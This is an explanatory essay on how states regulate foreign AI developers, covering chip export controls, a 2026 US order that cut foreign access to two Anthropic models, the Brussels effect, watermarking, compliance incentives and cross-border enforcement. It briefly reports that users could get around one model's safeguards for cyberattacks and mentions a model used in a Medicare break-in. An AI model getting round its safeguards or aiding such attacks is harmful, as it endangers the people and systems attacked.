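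Besides its blocking laws, China has export controls of its own. The rare earth measures that it suspended would have required licences for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths, which chip factories need, made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. This was close to a Chinese foreign direct product rule. China has also tried to reduce its reliance on American chips. In 2025 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws, and officials told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips and told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. These steps reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers in the short run, but they also guarantee customers for Huawei.

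### Washington's control over American models

A home state can also withhold its own developers' models from foreigners. The United States did so in June 2026, ten days after announcing a voluntary approach.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order required nothing of developers and stated that the part establishing the framework did not authorise compulsory licensing. It did not change the government's powers under other laws.

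On 12 June the Commerce Department used such a power against Anthropic, which had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. It ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and, as DW reported, Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government had heard that people could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models had them too.

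The government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says it most likely rested on the 2018 Act, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. BIS had often sent chip suppliers such letters about particular Chinese customers, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

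| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it meant for developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | They could offer the government early access |
| 12 June | Order to Anthropic | It had to cut off foreign nationals from two models |
| 26 June | Partial authorisation | It could give some vetted users Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Withdrawal of the order | It could restore access worldwide |
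| 19 November | Data centre rule | BIS formally dropped an unenforced export control on model weights |

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026). It could not tell which of its users were American, so it shut both models down for everyone. Foreign and American businesses both lost Fable 5 for 18 days. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the effect on its Canadian teams. HSF Kramer also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, at first only to approved organisations. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer may find it hard to treat such a request as voluntary.

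The US government had two models taken offline within hours, and no foreign regulator has done anything comparable. The European AI Office spent its first months of enforcement asking OpenAI and Anthropic for documents. But the United States acted for its own reasons, and the countries whose hospitals and companies relied on the models had no part in the decision to withdraw or restore them.

### Controlling inputs or regulating outputs

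Few governments can copy the American chip controls. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has the leading factories. Japan and South Korea supply other essential equipment and parts. Malaysia has more leverage than most countries without a frontier developer because it could set safety conditions for the data centres it hosts, though customers might then move to Thailand. By contrast, any state whose residents use AI can pass a law about outputs, even if it cannot enforce that law.

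Input controls take effect earlier. A developer without enough chips cannot train the model, whether it plans to sell it, publish it or keep it for internal use. Such controls would therefore reach an unreleased model like the one behind the Medicare break-in, which laws based on local sales would miss. But chip suppliers do not know whether a customer's model will be dangerous, so the controls also hold back harmless research. After training, refusing to sell the developer more chips can limit how many people it serves, but does not remove the model or any open weights the developer has published.

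An output law can require a safety test, a warning or an incident report, and the developer can keep its customers by complying. The American controls on China mainly deny supply. Their stated aim is to weaken Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, so more careful testing by a Chinese laboratory would not satisfy it. Licences could instead set conditions for supply. The January policy on H200 sales to China already requires independent testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The government could also require safety tests of the models that customers train, but checking the results would again raise the problem of inspecting a laboratory in China.

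Input controls also give their targets a reason to find substitutes. Withholding American chips makes Chinese alternatives more valuable, and better training methods let developers do more with the chips they have. The controls may still delay Chinese developers by several years, which could matter a great deal if AI keeps advancing quickly. An output law doesn't depend on a technological lead. If Moonshot switched entirely to Huawei's chips, Washington would lose much of its influence over the company, but Moonshot would still need access to the European market to sell subscriptions there.

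## When a foreign developer has reason to comply

A developer that no regulator can force to comply may still do so because it wants customers in the regulated market. Some companies go further and follow a large market's rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the city where the European Union writes many of the rules that spread this way.

Bradford gives five conditions for it:

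- the market is so large that companies don't want to lose it;
- the state has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules;
- its rules are stricter than other countries' rules;
- the thing it regulates cannot easily move away, which is true of consumers but not of capital;
- companies cannot cheaply make one version for that market and another for everyone else.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied these conditions to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published three months before ChatGPT came out. They expected some *de facto* effect, in which companies change what they sell outside the EU, and some *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law.

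The *de facto* effect depends on whether a company that has decided to comply in Europe keeps two versions of the product or gives everyone the European one. Keeping two versions is expensive if the developer has to change something early in development and then maintain separate software for each, while a single version is expensive if customers elsewhere dislike the changes the European rule requires. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected medical devices to follow European rules abroad more often than credit-scoring systems, whose markets tend to be regional.

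### Watermarks, delays and signatures

Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains one method. Often several next words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", and the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. Anthropic replaces that number with one derived from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can check whether a long passage fits the resulting pattern.

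Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with European law but applies it worldwide because the company does not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers all current Claude models, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud.

OpenAI faced the same rule but limited its default watermark to Europe. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that API customers elsewhere can switch it on. Bradford's last condition therefore seems to depend partly on how a company has built its service. Anthropic is still looking at other approaches, so its worldwide watermark may not last. The European rule may also not be the only reason for that watermark, since a very similar Californian law took effect on the same day, according to CREATe,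 a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

Watermarking is also an easy test of the Brussels effect because it costs so little. Anthropic says it does not make the model more expensive to run. The benefit to other countries is modest too. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 per cent of unedited 200-token passages.

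Safety testing is harder to divide by country than a watermark, since users in Paris and Chicago get the same model weights. If a European rule leads a developer to find and fix a dangerous ability before release, users everywhere get the safer model. OpenAI has published a governance framework explaining how its safety practices fit the EU's code of practice and other legal requirements, but it is hard to tell how much of its safety testing the company would have done without them. A developer can also release a model elsewhere first and finish the work required by European rules later.

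Companies hold some models back from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. According to Figueiredo's (2026) summary, 11 per cent arrived late or never in the EU, compared with 7 per cent in Britain. The GDPR was the main regulatory cause. The report found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its data stop just before the Commission gained its powers to enforce the Act. Britain has kept most of the GDPR in its own law, so the GDPR's wording cannot explain the whole gap between the EU and Britain.

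According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, many European policymakers suspect that companies delay products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being careful. Whatever the motive, withholding a dangerous model from Europe does not stop people elsewhere from using it against Europeans.

Signatures to the code of practice for general-purpose models are another measure of developers' willingness to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

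The code is voluntary, so Meta did not break the law by refusing to sign, but it has to show that it complies with the law in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Slaughter and May add that companies feel pressure to sign once their competitors have. The signatures show that most large American developers want good relations with the EU, but they are poor evidence of safer models, since a company may sign a code that describes what it already does.

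Other governments have copied the Act only in part. Slaughter and May see similarities in South Korea's law and a Brazilian bill, but lighter rules in Britain, in China and at the federal level in the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because American law would not be stricter than European law. They did not foresee the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide because the company could not separate American users from foreign ones. The order came from Anthropic's home government and had nothing to do with market access, but its effects spread beyond its intended targets for the same reason that the watermark is worldwide.

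### A simple model of the choice

Let *E* be the yearly profit a developer earns in a territory before paying for compliance, and *C* the yearly cost of complying. If the developer defies the law, it risks a fine *F*, which the regulator has a chance *p* of collecting. There is also a chance *q* that the regulator excludes it from the market, in which case it loses *E*. On average, its profit from the territory is then:

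- *E* − *C* if it complies;
- *E* − *qE* − *pF* if it defies the law;
- zero if it leaves.

Complying beats defying when *C* is less than *qE* + *pF*. It beats leaving when *C* is less than *E*. The developer complies only if both are true.

The numbers below are invented, and the amounts are in millions of euros.

| Developer | *E* | *C* | *F* | *p* | *q* | *qE* + *pF* | Most profitable choice |
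|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratory with European offices | 800 | 150 | 600 | 90% | 20% | 700 | Comply |
| Chinese firm selling through an API | 40 | 15 | 15 | 5% | 30% | 12.75 | Defy |
| Developer that only publishes weights | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 2% | 50% | 0.55 | Leave |

The American laboratory makes 650 by complying and 100 by defying the law. The expected fine, *pF*, is 540, which is enough to make the laboratory comply even if it were certain that nobody would ever ban its products.

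The Chinese firm makes 27.25 by defying the law and 25 by complying, so the decision is close. Doubling the fine to 30 would hardly matter, since the regulator would probably never collect it. Raising the chance of exclusion from 30 to 36 per cent would make the firm comply, as would cutting the cost of compliance from 15 to 12. DeepSeek's behaviour in Europe fits this pattern, as it made the cheap changes that regulators wanted and resisted the expensive ones.

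For the developer that publishes weights, compliance would cost twenty times what it earns in the territory. It would lose 0.05 on average by defying the law, so leaving is slightly better. But leaving may only require adding a sentence to the licence excluding the territory, as Tencent did, while people there keep downloading the weights.

The model leaves out a good deal. *C* has to include any punishment at home for obeying a foreign regulator, which could be the largest item for a Chinese company that needs permission to export its test results. It also has to include lost sales in other countries if the developer can comply only by changing its AI model everywhere. Executives may fear arrest more than any of these losses. A company that expects to dominate the world's AI industry may care little about one year's European profit, though it might then care more about keeping European customers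 in later years.

The most useful products may have the smallest *q*, because banning them would hurt the regulating state most. An alternative supplier makes the threat of a ban more believable but may bring its own risks. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that countries that treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure are exposed if Beijing changes its policy.

Small countries have less leverage because *E* is smaller. For this reason, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, considers a Brussels effect in AI more likely than a London effect. It also warns that strict British rules could deny people the technology without reducing global risks much. That is a danger if Britain acts alone, but less so if it adopts a rule that larger markets already enforce.

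### Harm larger than the company

The model describes when a developer will obey a rule, but the threat of punishment may still not make the developer careful enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company worth €50 billion has one chance in a thousand each year of causing €1 trillion of damage, and that a precaution costing €200 million a year would remove the risk. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents an average of €1 billion of damage a year. But the company cannot lose more than the €50 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only €50 million a year. If it cares only about money, it will skip the precaution, even if every court in the world would enforce a judgment against it.

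The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A larger fine does not solve it, since the company has nothing more to pay with. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because an insurer would want to see the company's precautions before setting a price. But no insurer could cover €1 trillion either.

A better approach is to penalise a company for omitting the precaution instead of for the disaster. A company certain to be fined €250 million for each year without the precaution would rather spend €200 million on it. But the regulator would still have to inspect a laboratory in another country and collect the fine.

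Penalties work better against cartels than against an AI-assisted epidemic, partly because a cartel does its damage gradually, through higher prices. An authority that discovers a cartel after five years can still stop it, take the profits and let some victims recover their losses. An AI-assisted epidemic could be over before any authority began to investigate. Even the AI Act's emergency measures help only if the Commission knows about the danger in time.

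Cartel members also choose to cause the harm and they profit from it, so a fine only has to take away more than they gained. A developer usually gains nothing when a stranger uses its model to attack a power station. The regulator has to persuade it to spend money guarding against strangers, who may live in a third country and have no reason to fear that regulator. After an attack, investigators may not be able to tell which model the attacker used, and a developer that expects never to be identified has little reason to worry about the size of the fine.

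Many developers would take precautions anyway, out of conscience or concern for their reputation, or because their own staff would be among the victims. But a regulator can't rely on these motives in the developers that take the risk least seriously, whose precautions matter most.

### Developers that belong to a state

A government laboratory may not be trying to make money abroad, in which case *E* is zero and the model does not apply to it. Courts also face the obstacle of sovereign immunity, the rule that they generally cannot hear a suit against a foreign state without that state's consent.

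Most countries now make an exception to sovereign immunity for commercial activity. A state-owned company that sells chatbot subscriptions abroad can expect customers and regulators there to treat it much like any other seller. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about the Turkish bank Halkbank, that the American statute on sovereign immunity does not protect state-owned companies from criminal prosecution. The Court left open whether older, judge-made rules might protect them.

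A private company does not share the immunity of the governments it serves. The Israeli company NSO Group, which sells spyware to governments, claimed immunity when WhatsApp sued it in California, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2021. A private AI developer that works for its country's army would probably not be immune either.

The law gives a foreign state the most protection from lawsuits when the state itself uses the model for spying or military operations. Ethiopia allegedly infected an American citizen's computer in Maryland with spyware and recorded his internet calls. A federal appeals court dismissed his lawsuit in 2017. The American statute has an exception for injuries in the United States, but the judges held that it applies only if the entire wrong takes place there, and the Ethiopian operators had planned and launched the attack from abroad. An American court would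 probably dismiss a lawsuit over an attack by a foreign government's AI agent for the same reason. English law may be more generous to victims. In 2022 the High Court in London let a Saudi dissident living in Britain sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones.

Winning a lawsuit against a foreign state would still not guarantee payment, since its embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves are usually safe from seizure. Governments respond to one another's attacks with sanctions, expulsions of diplomats or operations of their own, and a safety regulator has no part in most of these responses.

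### Certifying the home state

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation set minimum standards for AI oversight and certify each state whose regulator meets them, rather than certifying companies directly. Participating states would forbid imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those states.

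Aviation already works somewhat like this. American officials rate each country's aviation authority, not only its airlines. When they downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the country regained its rating in 2023.

The main advantage is that the home state does the inspecting. Its officials can enter the laboratory, interview engineers and enforce a fine, and nobody has to send secret test results abroad. The threat also puts pressure on the one government that can change the developer's legal duties, as it did when Congress threatened to delist Chinese companies over their audits. A small country could rely on the certificate without building its own expert agency.

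But the states that most need certifying are the United States and China, and neither has much reason to submit to outside judgment. If the organisation certified them for political reasons, its certificate would be worthless. If it refused, the other members would have to give up American or Chinese AI, and perhaps a large share of ordinary imports as well, because AI now writes so much of the world's software. Customs officers could hardly tell which products contained a particular model's code. The proposal also exempts military laboratories, because it covers only civilian AI, and an import ban does not stop an attacker who exports nothing to the member states.

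The proposal seems most useful for willing countries that trade heavily with one another. It would be much less useful against a superpower that refused to join.

### Accepting one another's tests

Governments could start smaller by agreeing to accept the results of each other's safety evaluations. The EU and the United States already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. Under a similar agreement for AI, a developer in Toronto could have a Canadian institute test its model for dangerous abilities, and European and Korean regulators would accept the report without repeating the tests.

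This would lower *C*. If it cut the Chinese firm's compliance cost from 15 to 10 in the example above, the firm would comply without any regulator raising a fine or threatening a ban. The tester could also keep the most dangerous findings at home and send only its conclusions abroad. Slaughter and May suggest that independent testing before release could have more force than the AI Act, which mostly leaves testing to the developers.

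*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares American state laws with foreign ones and finds four shared elements: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The details differ much more. Of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, only the EU and South Korea define the models they cover by a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold, and their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. A regulator cannot simply accept a foreign certificate if the two laws impose different requirements on different models.

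Recognition also requires trust, because a home state may go easy on its most valuable company and developers may choose whichever recognised institute is least demanding. Regulators could guard against this by repeating a sample of one another's tests and withdrawing recognition from an institute that missed too much. That would take skilled staff and access to the models, which many countries lack. It would be easiest to start with a few narrow tests, such as whether a model helps users make nerve agents, and add others as the methods improved.

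### Duties on cloud hosts and app stores

A regulating state can also impose duties on companies within its jurisdiction. It could forbid app stores to offer a chatbot unless the developer has filed a safety report, or require cloud companies to check who is renting large amounts of computing power. The US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs.

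The argument for such duties is that Apple, Google and Amazon have property and customers in most large markets and will usually obey a clear order. The duties would make exclusion more likely without help from the developer's home state. In the example above, an app store rule that raised the Chinese firm's *q* from 30 to 50 per cent would make complying clearly more profitable than defying. The rule would have to be compulsory, since a regulator's report did not get DeepSeek's app removed in Germany.

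An app store can remove an app but not the developer's website. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents, but it might have to inspect private data to learn what the customer's model does, and many customers would reasonably refuse. Companies that are penalized for hosting a dangerous model but not for rejecting a safe one will tend to turn away small developers that cannot afford lawyers.

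Hosts can also move their servers out of a country to avoid its rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* quotes internet policy expert Konstantinos Komaitis's warning that burdensome British rules for online platforms would drive hosting companies to do so. This matters less if a duty applies to every company serving customers in the country, wherever its servers are, but such a duty is harder to enforce against a host with no local business.

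Websites that distribute model weights are the most attractive target for regulation because a few of them handle a large share of the downloads. Requiring them to check the most capable models before listing them would at least slow the spread of a dangerous one. Once copies were circulating, though, the rule would mostly inconvenience people who had no plans to misuse the model.
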